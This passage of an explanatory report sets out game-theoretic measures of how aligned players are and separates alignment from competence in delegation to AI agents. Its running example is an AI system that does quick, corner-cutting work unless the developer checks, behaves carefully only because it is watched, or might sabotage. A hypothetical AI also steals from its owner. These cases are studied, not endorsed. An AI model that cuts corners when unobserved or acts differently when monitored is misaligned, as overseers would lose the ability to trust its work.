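Another approach is to rescale payoffs so that some statistic, such as the range or variance, is the same for every player. The best-known version, the zero–one rule, equalises the range by giving each player's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares this rule with several alternatives, including equalising the variance. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and needs to compare how much is at stake according to each, but the mathematical problem is the same.

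The following table applies four of these rules to the developer's game. The multiplier applies to the system's payoffs, and the coco values are in the original units.

| What we equalise | Multiplier | Coco value | Coco value if we list Quick twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 3.2, 2.8 | 3.2, 2.8 |
| Variance | 1.03 | 3.21, 2.77 | 3.16, 2.99 |
| Best minus average | 1.2 | 3.25, 2.63 | 3.29, 2.52 |
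| Average minus worst | 0.86 | 3.16, 2.98 | 3.10, 3.29 |

Both players' payoffs happen to run from −2 to 4, so equalising the range changes nothing, and the other rules don't change much. The last column is more worrying, because the coco value doesn't depend on duplicate actions by itself but does if we choose the units by any rule that uses averages. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post comparing rules of this kind, makes the same point about duplicates in general. Of the five rules it considers, only equalising the range is unaffected by duplicates, though it adds that this advantage matters less if we have a meaningful way to weight the outcomes.

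Equalising the range has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the two most extreme outcomes. Adding sabotage as an option would widen the developer's range from 6 to 14 and leave the system's at 6. We would then have to multiply the system's payoffs by 2.33 to equalise the ranges, even though the system would never choose sabotage.

*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively argues for variance normalisation on the grounds that every theory, or every person, should have an equal say. The paper turns this idea into axioms in two ways, and variance is the only rule that follows from reasonable axioms in both. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

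Some rules also have a practical interpretation. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the gap between a player's best and average payoffs is what they would pay to learn their own preferences if they would otherwise have to choose at random. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives similar interpretations of other rules, but finds that variance doesn't seem to have one, because it depends on squared utilities.

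We also have to decide which choices to include when rescaling payoffs. A "narrow" rule rescales them separately for each decision, while a "broad" rule rescales them once, across all the decisions that might come up. *Statistical normalization methods* argues for the broad version, partly because every narrow rule can produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A. If the developer used a narrow rule, the weight given to the system's payoffs would vary from job to job, depending on what else the system could have done. A broad rule avoids this but needs a list of future jobs and their probabilities, which the four-cell table doesn't contain.

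All of these rules set each player's scale from that player's payoffs alone. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* contrasts them with collective rules, in which one player's scale can depend on the other's payoffs. Nash's bargaining solution is an example. In the earlier vendor example, it counted each of vendor 2's dollars as three, a rate that can't be worked out from vendor 2's payoffs alone.

### Can we compare two people's utilities at all?

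Economists have long disputed whether any of these rules could be correct. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can learn by introspection what is going on in another person's mind, so there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions. He later acknowledged that economists may need such comparisons for ethical purposes, but regarded them as value judgments, not science. Kenneth Arrow built his theory of social choice on the assumption that the comparisons have no meaning, which remains the orthodox view in economics.

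The view that utility can't be compared between people fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of utility, which leaves each person's unit arbitrary. But the everyday evidence against this view is strong. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If the answer is obviously no, we must be able to make some comparisons.

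*Welfare economics*, an essay that defends them, uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit of utility would be the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and each such increase would count equally, whoever has it. This gives the unit a psychological meaning, but it would measure feelings instead of preferences. It would also be little help with the developer's game, where the system's payoffs stand for rewards that shaped its behaviour. To use Edgeworth's unit there, we would have to settle whether the system feels anything, which we don't need to do to write down those rewards.

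According to *Statistical normalization methods*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only the strength of preferences, the zero–one rule is the only possible basis for comparison. Sen had already pointed out in 1970 that other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One such rule sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and the sum over all outcomes to 1. Symmetry is therefore not enough to choose a rule, and someone who hates all but one of the options will fare differently under this rule than under the zero–one rule.

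Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, takes a position between Robbins and the defenders of comparison. He derives social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. He argues that the more factual information we have about the people involved, the more the weights can have an objective basis instead of depending on value judgments.

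In the developer's game, whether the players' payoffs need to be compared depends on the purpose. Predicting behaviour requires no comparison, because each player's best response depends only on their own payoffs. A comparison is needed to divide the gains from a contract, unless the parties can agree on a price, and to calculate a percentage of common interest. For the percentage, a moral judgment about whose payoffs matter may not provide the right kind of comparison. A developer who thinks the system's payoffs have no moral importance might want to multiply them by zero, but C and Z would then be the same size, and the share would be 50% whatever the system's preferences were.

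We may not need an exact exchange rate. Sen responded to the Nero example by allowing a range of weights and accepting only the conclusions that hold for all of them. Suppose we know only that the right multiplier for the system's payoffs is between one-half and two. Accept/Careful is then the best joint outcome throughout the range, and the developer's coco value stays between 3 and 3.38. The system's coco value is much less certain, ranging from 2.31 to 4. The correlation is −0.10 whatever the multiplier, but it still depends on counting the four outcomes equally.

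## Whether alignment belongs to the payoffs or to what players do

Every percentage so far describes a table of payoffs. The developer's game is 58% common interest, or 45% after centring, whether the system does all of its jobs carefully or none of them. But a developer who wants to know how aligned the system is may care more about how it behaves than about the payoffs.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, started a debate about this in 2021 by asking on the forum LessWrong, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*. Constant-sum games seem to give players the least aligned incentives possible, and common-payoff games the most. Turner asked how to place other games between these extremes, and what we would need to know besides the payoffs.

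The question came out of research on power that Turner did with Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner was supervising. They had shown that in a constant-sum game the players' total power, formally defined, is the same at every equilibrium, so one player can have more only if another has less. They wanted to know how scarce power is when players are partly aligned.

Turner suggested four conditions for an answer:

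1. Constant-sum games should get the lowest score and common-payoff games the highest.
2. The score should probably depend on the players' strategies, because different parts of a table can create different incentives.
3. One player's alignment with the other may differ from the other's alignment with them. If one prisoner always cooperates and the other always defects, only the first seems aligned with the other.
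4. Changing either player's units or zero point should make no difference.

Jonas Moss, a reader, noticed that no measure can meet the first condition for every game. If both players get 1 whatever they do, the game is both constant-sum and common-payoff, so it would need both the lowest and the highest score. Moss would give it the highest, because the players can't do any better. Another reader would leave the score undefined, like division by zero.

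Other games have the same problem if we ignore nonstrategic payoffs. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) maps two-by-two games this way. The game at the origin, which it names "Dominant", is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-payoff game. So a measure based only on incentives can't meet Turner's first condition even for some games in which the players have real choices.

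### Answers based on payoffs

The simplest suggested measure of alignment was the correlation between the players' payoffs, which doesn't depend on either player's units. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* had already varied this correlation to move randomly generated games smoothly from pure conflict to pure common interest. In very large games of that kind, the correlation is the only feature of the payoffs that matters, but in a small game the arrangement of payoffs in the cells matters too.

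Turner and Stavrianos had considered correlation and weren't satisfied. It is the same in both directions, it doesn't depend on what the players do, and it counts every outcome equally, including those that no sensible player would reach. Turner illustrated the last problem with this game:

| Row player, column player | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

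The row player does better playing top whatever the column player does, so the column player plays right and both get 2. The correlation is 0.93. If we change the bottom-left cell to (−5, 5), the row player still plays top and both still get 2, but the correlation falls to −0.92.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) deals with this by making the weights explicit. It defines alignment as the correlation between two parties' objectives under a stated probability distribution over the relevant situations. A figure such as −0.10 for the developer's game then clearly depends on the weights, which we still have to choose.

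Mykhailo Odintsov proposed counting cells instead. We mark each player's best cell for each action of the other player, then count the marks the two players share. In the developer's game, the developer's marks are on Accept/Careful and Check/Quick and the system's are on the other two cells, so the score is zero. But a cell with both players' marks is an equilibrium in pure strategies, so this rule counts equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma scores 50%, because each player has two marks and they share the one on mutual defection.

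Stavrianos's answer starts from two inequalities:

total payoff the players get ≤ highest total in the table ≤ sum of each player's own highest payoff.

The first is the coordination inequality, and the gap between its two sides is what the players lose by not reaching the best joint outcome. The second is the alignment inequality, and its gap is how much less they would get at that outcome than if each could somehow get their own favourite outcome at the same time. In the equilibrium of the developer's game, the three quantities are 3, 6 and 8. The 6 is twice the best payoff in the common-interest part, C.

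Stavrianos's alignment metric is the highest total payoff minus the sum of the players' individual maximums, which is 6 − 8 = −2 in the developer's game. The metric is zero in a common-interest game, because the same outcome is best for both players. A constant-sum game never has a coordination gap, so any shortfall comes from the alignment gap.

However, the metric has no fixed scale. Matching pennies also scores −2, although it is pure conflict, and tripling the stakes changes its score to −6. Doubling the system's payoffs in the developer's game changes the score from −2 to −4. *"Zero Sum" Is a Misnomer* objects to all such totals because "you can't sum utilities without providing extra assumptions".

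Another weakness, which Stavrianos acknowledges, is that one implausible outcome can change the score drastically. Suppose the developer could also hand over its whole budget, giving the developer a payoff of −100 and the system a payoff of 20. The developer would never do this, but the score would fall from −2 to −18.

The names of the two gaps can also mislead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three quantities are 2, 6 and 10. The coordination gap is 4, but better coordination alone wouldn't close it, because each player would still gain by defecting. In Deadlock, where the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are swapped, the quantities are 6, 6 and 10. The alignment metric is −4 in both games, and only the coordination gap differs.

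Another proposal in the discussion combines the two gaps into a score from 0 to 1. The score is how far the players' total payoff is along the range from the lowest total in the table to the sum of the individual maximums. In the developer's game these limits are −2 and 8, so the equilibrium total of 3 scores 0.5. Of the missing 0.5, 0.3 comes from the coordination gap and 0.2 from the alignment gap. Every outcome of a zero-sum game scores 0. This welfare score depends on behaviour as well as payoffs, but it gives one number for both players. One reader objected that a player who always cooperates and one who always defects shouldn't share a score.

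The index of competitiveness, the share of the centred payoffs that belongs to the zero-sum part, has been tested more than any of these proposals. Demuynck and colleagues designed it for the same range of games, from 0 for common interest to 1 for pure conflict. It fails Turner's other conditions because it ignores strategies, gives both players the same value and changes if only one player's payoffs are rescaled.

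But the index does help to explain how people behave. Demuynck and colleagues report that people cooperate more in games with a lower index. Across the payoffs in their data on prisoner's dilemma experiments, the index has a correlation of 0.64 with the risk of cooperating with someone who defects, but almost none (−0.01) with the temptation to defect against someone who cooperates.

Their formula for the fund game, in which each of N people receives α dollars for every dollar contributed, is

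index = (N − 1)/((αN − 1)² + N − 1).

The size of the zero-sum part doesn't depend on α, so a higher return lowers the index only by enlarging the common-interest part. If α = 1/N, the index is 1, because each dollar contributed returns one dollar to the group. The total stays constant, and contributing only moves money between players.

### How well an action serves the other player

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave the answer that Turner accepted. Suppose we want to know how aligned player B is with player A. We hold A's strategy fixed and work out the best and worst average payoffs that B could have given A. B's score is how far A's actual average lies between the two:

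alignment of B with A = (A's actual payoff − worst B could do)/(best B could do − worst B could do).

The score is 1 if B does the best it can for A and 0 if B does the worst it can for A. B's own payoffs don't appear in the formula and matter only if we use them to predict B's behaviour, for instance by assuming B plays a best response or both players are in equilibrium.

In the developer's game, careful work is always better for the developer than quick work, so the system's score is the share of jobs it does carefully. In equilibrium the developer accepts two-thirds of jobs, so careful work would give the developer an average of 10/3 and quick work an average of −4/3. The actual average is 1, halfway between the two, so the system scores 1/2.

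The following table shows how the score changes with the developer's policy if the system acts in its own interest:

| Developer's policy | What the system does | Worst, actual and best for the developer | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Quick | −2, −2, 4 | 0 |
| Accept two-thirds of jobs | Careful half the time (equilibrium) | −4/3, 1, 10/3 | 1/2 |
| Check slightly more than a third | Careful | about −4/3, 10/3, 10/3 | 1 |
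| Always check | Careful | 0, 2, 2 | 1 |

Kosoy's measure meets Turner's fourth condition, because changing A's units or zero point affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally. It also meets the third. In equilibrium the developer's alignment with the system is 2/3, because the developer accepts two-thirds of jobs and accepting is better for the system than checking. Listing an action twice doesn't change the measure, though it can change the correlation and the index.

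The measure is undefined when B can't affect A's payoff. This happens at Accept/Careful when we measure the developer's alignment with the system, because the system gets 2 for careful work whether or not the developer checks it. Turner suggested a score of 1 in such cases because B can't act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined because we could equally well call B perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed. I think Kosoy is right, since a score of 1 would give B credit for something B had no power over.

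A bigger problem is that the score is undefined in the equilibrium of matching pennies. If the row player shows heads half the time, nothing the column player does changes the row player's average payoff. Kosoy's remedy is to let the column player choose after seeing the row player's strategy. If the row player shows heads, a column player who wants to win shows tails and scores 0.

A column player, B, who shows heads in order to lose would score 1, so a selfless B can be fully aligned even in a zero-sum game. Turner hadn't expected this but considers it correct. B is guaranteed to get the lowest score in a zero-sum game only if we also assume that B plays a best response.

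The formula also compares an action with the worst one available, so adding a worse one can raise B's score. If the system could sabotage the job, leaving the developer with −10, its equilibrium behaviour would stay the same, but its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.825. Even a system that did only quick work for a developer who accepted everything would score 0.57 instead of 0. A dangerous system would get credit for harm it could have done but didn't, so we shouldn't use the measure to compare systems with different abilities.

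### Outcomes or incentives

A reader called gjm agreed that Kosoy had measured something useful, but not that it was what Turner had asked for. gjm argued that agents and incentives can be aligned or misaligned, while outcomes are just good or bad for someone. When people call an AI system aligned, they mean that it would tend to act in their interests across a wide range of situations, not that it did the right thing once.

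We could avoid the objection by treating everything the system ever does as one huge game and its whole program as one strategy. But gjm points out that a high score would then just mean the system's behaviour is good for us overall, which we could say without the formula.

The developer's game shows why the objection matters. Suppose a developer checks everything two systems do. One system is careful by habit, and the other only because the developer would catch any carelessness. Both score 1. If the developer stops checking, the first still scores 1 and the second drops to 0. A developer deciding whether to stop needs to know which kind of system they have, and they can't learn that from the score under full checking.

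gjm suggests looking at B's best response to every strategy A might choose. In a zero-sum game it always gives A the worst result available, and in a common-interest game it always gives the best, leaving aside cases where B's choice makes no difference to A. The developer's game lies in between. The system's best response scores 0 if the developer checks less than a third of jobs and 1 if the developer checks more. If we count all checking rates equally, the system's interests favour the developer at two-thirds of them.

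That figure extends gjm's idea and does not appear in the original comment. It depends on incentives and not on either player's units, so it avoids some of the problems with correlation. But it again requires weights, this time on the developer's policies, and the threshold of one-third is more useful to a developer than the average.

Rafael Harth gave a different reason for keeping behaviour out of the measure. Suppose an AI system can steal from its owner, gaining 2 while the owner loses 10. The owner could steal too, but the system is much more powerful and would kill the owner in response. So the system steals and the owner does nothing. Now suppose the owner becomes just as powerful, so each can steal from the other on the same terms. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating in it if both players reason alike. If the system follows such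 a theory, it stops stealing. A measure based on behaviour would then count it as aligned, although its attitude to the owner is the same and only the owner's power has changed.

Harth's own measure ranks B's actions twice, by how good they are for A and by how good they are for B, assuming both times that A gets to respond. B is aligned if the rankings agree. They are opposite in the prisoner's dilemma and agree completely in the developer's game. If the developer could see the work before choosing, it would accept careful work, for payoffs of (4, 2), and check quick work, for payoffs of (0, −2), so both sides prefer the result of careful work.

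By this measure, the developer and the system have no conflict, and trouble arises only because the developer can't see how the system worked. This is a helpful way to describe hidden action, but a developer who can't see the work would be unwise to rely on the score.

### What payoffs mean if a player ignores them

Kosoy's measure allows B to act against B's own payoffs, and some readers doubted that this makes sense. One, writing as Dagon, argued that payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so someone who doesn't maximise them is playing a different game from the one in the table. On this view, the table determines how aligned the players are, and the correlation of their payoffs is the right measure.

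Turner replied with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. If you hunt the stag, one partner may join you, while another may hunt a hare instead, lowering their own payoff and ruining yours. The payoff table is the same in both cases, but Turner would call the second partner less aligned with you.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked what the numbers in the table mean in that case, and how a player can choose not to follow them if they represent preferences. Turner answered that an agent can have preferences and still be bad at acting on them. Shah accepted this for occasional mistakes, but not for an agent that does the exact opposite of what it supposedly wants, because it is then unclear what "wants" means. Shah also thought the main strength of Kosoy's formula was that it doesn't need B's payoffs.

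Shah's objection is strong if payoffs are von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which are defined to represent a player's choices. It is weaker for the system in the running example, whose payoffs can stand for the reward used in training. There is no contradiction in a system working carefully where quick work would earn more reward. But we couldn't then use its rewards to predict its behaviour or calculate an equilibrium, so we would have to get the score of 1/2 by watching the system work.

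gjm offered a way to keep both ideas. The numbers in the table might be dollars, or some other result that the players don't necessarily try to maximise. Each player's real preferences could then depend on both players' results, and alignment would be a matter of how much weight each gives to the other's. It would belong to the player and have little to do with any particular game.

Another contributor to *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* sketched a scale of this kind. A player at 0 helps others only when doing so doesn't lower its own payoff, a player at 1 tries to maximise the total payoff, and a player far above 1 cares almost entirely about the others.

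When the developer accepts everything, quick work raises the system's payoff by 2 and lowers the developer's by 6. The system will therefore work carefully if it values each unit of the developer's payoff at more than a third of a unit of its own. Careful work is then dominant, so the developer can safely accept it, and Accept/Careful becomes the only equilibrium.

This seems to me the most informative answer for the developer's game, because it shows how much concern for the developer would be enough to make checking unnecessary. But it requires a common unit, because doubling the numbers for the system's payoffs raises the required weight to two-thirds.

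### Choosing a measure

The measures give different results even for the simplest games. Kosoy's measure and the welfare score are calculated assuming equilibrium play, with both drivers keeping left.

| Game | Correlation | Index of competitiveness | Stavrianos's metric | Kosoy's measure | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and system | −0.10 | 0.55 | −2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 0.85 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
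| Deadlock | −0.69 | 0.85 | −4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 | −2 | undefined | 0 |
| Two drivers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Deadlock scores 0 on Kosoy's measure, even though both players reach the best total by following their own interests. It scores 0 because the measure covers only one player's contribution at a time, and each player would get more if the other cooperated. The welfare score is better for judging how well the pair do together.

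Kosoy's measure captures the harm that the potential–harmonic split leaves out. It depends on how an action affects the other player, so defectors score 0 in the prisoner's dilemma but 1 in the common-interest game with the same incentives.

The index is more useful for predicting how people will behave in a game they haven't played yet. In the fund game, Kosoy's measure would be 0 for selfish players whether the return is 40 or 80 cents, because contributing nothing is the worst they can do for one another. The index is much lower when the return is 80 cents, which fits the finding that real people cooperate more when the index is lower.

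Kosoy's measure is practical for a developer because it needs only the developer's own payoffs, a record of what the system did, and an estimate of the best and worst it could have done. But a low score could mean either that the system cut corners or that it tried to do careful work and failed. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood later proposed separate measures for these two kinds of failure.

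## Separating alignment from competence when people delegate to AI agents

Making an AI system more capable helps if it pursues the right goal badly, but makes things worse if it pursues the wrong goal. When several people delegate tasks to AI agents that interact, the agents may also get in one another's way, even if each serves its own principal well. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) covers all of these failures in one model.

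### Two payoff tables

A delegation game has the same number of principals and agents. Each agent acts for one principal, and the principals take no actions themselves. The model needs two payoff tables with the same rows and columns, one for the agents and one for the principals.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars pick the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront.

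| First car, second car | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The passengers have tastes of their own:

| First passenger, second passenger | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The Autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it, which gives the passengers payoffs of 2 and 3. Both passengers would be happiest with the first car on the beachfront and the second on the Autobahn, which would give them 4 and 6.

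Most of the trouble comes from the first car's payoffs. If we replaced them with its passenger's, the second car would still take the Autobahn, the first would take the beachfront, and both passengers would get their favourite outcome without cooperation between the cars. Replacing only the second car's payoffs would not help its passenger, because the first car would still take the Autobahn, and the second passenger then gets 3 on either road.

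Sourbut and colleagues call a failure between an agent and its principal a problem of control, and a failure among the agents a problem of cooperation. Either kind of failure can come from a lack of alignment or capability, so there are four things to measure.

### Five conditions and four measures

Sourbut and colleagues set five conditions for the measures:

1. The four measures can take any combination of values.
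2. An agent and its principal score 1 for alignment only if their preferences are identical, and 0 only if they are opposite. A group scores 1 only if all its members have identical preferences.
3. Agents with full capability reach the highest total payoff available to them. If they are also fully aligned with their principals, the principals get their highest total too.
4. If a group is perfectly aligned, its best outcome gives every member their own highest payoff.
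5. Rewriting a player's payoffs in other units doesn't affect the individual measures. The group measures may change, but only if the rewriting changes how the group's total ranks the outcomes.

To compare a principal's payoffs with an agent's, we first standardise both by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of size. The paper allows several choices. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If p is the principal's standardised list of payoffs and a is the agent's, **individual alignment** is

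IA = 1 − ‖p − a‖/2.

Each list, treated as a vector, has length 1, so the distance between the two is at most 2, and it is 2 only when one list is the negative of the other. The first car scores 0.24 and the second 0.90.

The choice of norm makes some difference. In an appendix, Sourbut and colleagues measure size by the largest entry and get 1/3 and 5/6 for the same cars. This norm keeps the arithmetic simple but breaks the second condition. Under it, the payoffs (−1, 0, 1) are as far from (1, 1, −1) as from (1, 0, −1), although only (1, 0, −1) reverses every preference.

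**Individual capability** is how well an agent serves its own preferences, given what the others do:

IC = (agent's actual payoff − worst it could get)/(best it could get − worst it could get).

This is Kosoy's formula with the agent's own payoffs in place of the other player's. Both cars score 1 on the Autobahn, since neither could do better for itself by switching.

**Collective alignment** compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total. Let sᵢ be the size of agent i's payoffs as a share of all the agents' sizes, and let g be the average of the agents' standardised payoffs, weighted by those shares. Then

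CA = 1 − Σ sᵢ‖g − aᵢ‖.

The two cars score 0.35. When two players' payoffs are the same size, the formula reduces to the one for individual alignment. When the sizes differ, the score is higher, and it can be absurdly high. In matching pennies with a prize of 100 for one player and 1 for the other, the score is 0.96, although the players' preferences are exactly opposed, because losses by the player with the smaller prize barely affect the total. The second condition allows this because it specifies only what a perfect score means for a group.

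**Collective capability** is the agents' success at avoiding the losses that selfish play would cause. Let T be the highest average payoff the agents could reach together, and E their average in the worst equilibrium. Let F be the lowest average they could end up with if each made mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. CC is the fraction for which the agents are sure of an average of at least

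F + CC × (T − E).

For agents that make no mistakes, F equals E, and CC is how far they get from the worst equilibrium towards their best outcome. For the cars, E is 3 and T is 4. They score 0 if both take the Autobahn and 1 if they always take different roads. The measure doesn't depend on whether agents coordinate by talking, making binding commitments or following a traffic rule.

This arrangement also settles a question that divided Turner and his readers, because it determines alignment from payoffs and capability from behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues consider measuring alignment using only the outcomes that occur in equilibrium, but decide against it because capability affects which outcomes occur. In their view, two parties disagree just as much about an outcome whether or not it happens.

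The drawback, which Turner complained about, is that individual alignment can depend heavily on payoffs that no sensible player would reach. Both players get 2 in each of his two games, but changing one such cell lowers individual alignment from about 0.8 to 0.02.

### Individual alignment and the zero-sum part

Individual alignment is the sum-and-difference split in another form. Sourbut and colleagues note in an appendix that the distance ‖p − a‖ equals √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The step from this formula to the split is original to this report, as are the Euclidean scores for the cars and the other examples.

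With payoffs standardised in this way, the common-interest share is (1 + ρ)/2, so the zero-sum share is (1 − ρ)/2. That is the square of ‖p − a‖/2, the quantity that the formula for individual alignment subtracts from 1:

IA = 1 − √(zero-sum share) = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

If we treat the developer as the principal and the AI system as the agent, the correlation is −0.10, the zero-sum share is 55% and individual alignment is about 0.26.

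| Zero-sum share | Correlation | Individual alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% (second car) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 55% (developer's game) | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| 58% (first car) | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

The 45% common-interest share of the developer's game and its alignment score of 0.26 express the same quantity on two scales. The square root makes the score fall steeply near the top, where 1% of conflict lowers it from 1 to 0.9. It also gives an agent whose preferences are uncorrelated with its principal's a score of 0.29, so 0.5 isn't neutral. A completely indifferent agent scores exactly 0.5, because its standardised payoffs are all zero.

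Like the correlation it is based on, the score does not depend on units, but it also has the correlation's weaknesses. For example, if we list the system's quick work as two identical actions, individual alignment drops from 0.26 to 0.22.

### Why aligned agents can still fail their principals

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost everything they have at stake even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and never makes a mistake. This can happen even in a game with only one equilibrium. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each principal nearly 1 and mutual defection gives each nearly 0, while a lone defector gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. The agents defect, as their principals would have done, so each principal gets nearly 0.

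Players can do badly even when their interests conflict only slightly. Sourbut and colleagues also use the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one. If the amounts differ, whoever named less also gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. In the usual version, the amounts are whole numbers from 2 to 100 and the bonus and penalty are each 2. Each player wants to undercut the other by 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although they could have had 100 each.

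The zero-sum part accounts for only 0.7% of this game after centring, and collective alignment is 0.92. As the range of amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the share of the possible payoff that the players lose approaches 100%. This is the clearest example of why the zero-sum share should not be used to predict how a game will turn out. The players' interests nearly coincide across the whole payoff table, but the small conflicting part determines their choice at each step.

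Even when agents cooperate perfectly and share their vendors' preferences, they can fail to maximise the vendors' total profit. Suppose the two hot-dog vendors delegate to agents that rank every outcome and every gamble as the vendors do. The first agent's payoffs equal its vendor's profit in dollars, while the second agent's are four times its vendor's profit. With the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport, the agents' total is 600 + 4 × 80 = 920. With the locations swapped, it is 240 + 4 × 200 = 1,040. Agents that cooperate to maximise their own total therefore choose the swapped locations, and the vendors earn $440 in total instead of $680.

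That outcome is still Pareto-optimal, and Sourbut and colleagues prove that outcomes always are when alignment and capability are perfect. The principals are guaranteed their highest total only if the agents' payoffs are also in the same proportion to one another as the principals' payoffs. The third condition holds only with this extra requirement, which they call calibration.

Calibration brings back the problem of a common unit, and it is unclear what an AI agent's units could mean. Sourbut and colleagues accept that "agent welfare" may be meaningless for artificial systems. They answer that agents who cooperate until no mutual gain remains must have struck a particular bargain, and that, apart from some edge cases, any such bargain can be described by a set of weights on the agents' payoffs. The weights show whom the bargain favours. They might come from the principals' instructions or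 from the rate at which the agents trade one good for another, and they need not be fair.

### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem combines these failures into one inequality. Let L be the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the average they get. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − F) + (1 − CC)(T − E)] + R.

Here n is the number of principals, and Mᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, which we divided by to standardise them. K is a constant that depends on the norm and can be 1 for the Euclidean norm. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

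The first term grows as the agents' preferences diverge from their principals'. In the square brackets, E − F is what the agents may lose through their own mistakes, and (1 − CC)(T − E) is what they may lose by failing to work together. R accounts for poor calibration. It is zero if one conversion factor fits every principal-agent pair, or if the agents all have the same preferences and r is chosen suitably.

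In the car example, when both cars take the Autobahn, the passengers average 2.5 instead of the possible 5, a loss of 2.5. The misalignment term is 3.0, nearly three-quarters of it from the first car. The cars make no mistakes, and the cooperation and calibration terms add a total of 1.3, so the theorem limits the loss to 4.3. The worst outcome in the table gives the passengers an average of 1.5, so they could lose at most 3.5 anyway, and the theorem's limit adds no information. It becomes useful only when the agents are already close to perfect.

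A separate inequality for collective alignment limits the average of Stavrianos's alignment gap over the players. For the cars, the average gap is 2 and the limit is 2.8.

Mistakes can matter more than their small place in the formula suggests. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any size of error, however small, there is a game whose equilibrium is ideal for every agent but in which errors of that size can leave them all close to the worst possible result. In that case, each agent is responding almost perfectly to the others' mistakes.

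### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on simulated games. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those capabilities could reach, and averaged the principals' payoffs over those outcomes.

The principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. Low collective alignment also limited how well the principals could do, even when everything else was nearly ideal. The same pattern appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures held anywhere from 0 to 1, though the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and at lower values. In another set of 100,000 simulated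 games, poor calibration caused losses even when the agents were fully aligned and reached their own highest total.

These experiments show how large the effects are in typical random games. They don't test whether the measures suit real AI systems, because the program built each game to have the chosen degree of alignment.

A second experiment tested how well an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Across 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Alignment can be estimated as a correlation from a sample of payoffs. To judge capability, the observer also has to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and agents of fixed ability may never reveal this. Sourbut and colleagues had to assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer can watch the agents both alone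 and together. Even then, their method gives only upper limits on capability.

The result is less encouraging for alignment than it looks, because the observer in the experiment sees the agents' payoffs, while the developer of a real AI system usually sees only its behavior.

Suppose the developer accepts everything and the system does a proportion q of its jobs carefully. The system's individual capability is q if its preferences exactly match the developer's, and 1 − q if they are exactly opposite. A record of 90% careful work could come from a loyal system that fails one time in ten or from a hostile system that is very bad at doing harm. The second explanation is less plausible, but the record can't exclude it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that even favoring simple explanations isn't enough to infer the preferences of an agent that may be irrational.

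So someone can use the model to separate alignment from competence only if they have evidence about the agent's preferences besides its conduct. The training reward could serve as that evidence, but a system may not have learned to pursue it. In the developer's game, a system that works carefully when the developer accepts everything gets a reward of 2 when it could have had 4. Its individual capability computed from the reward would be 0, though the developer would hardly call it incompetent.

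### More agents, and principals who act

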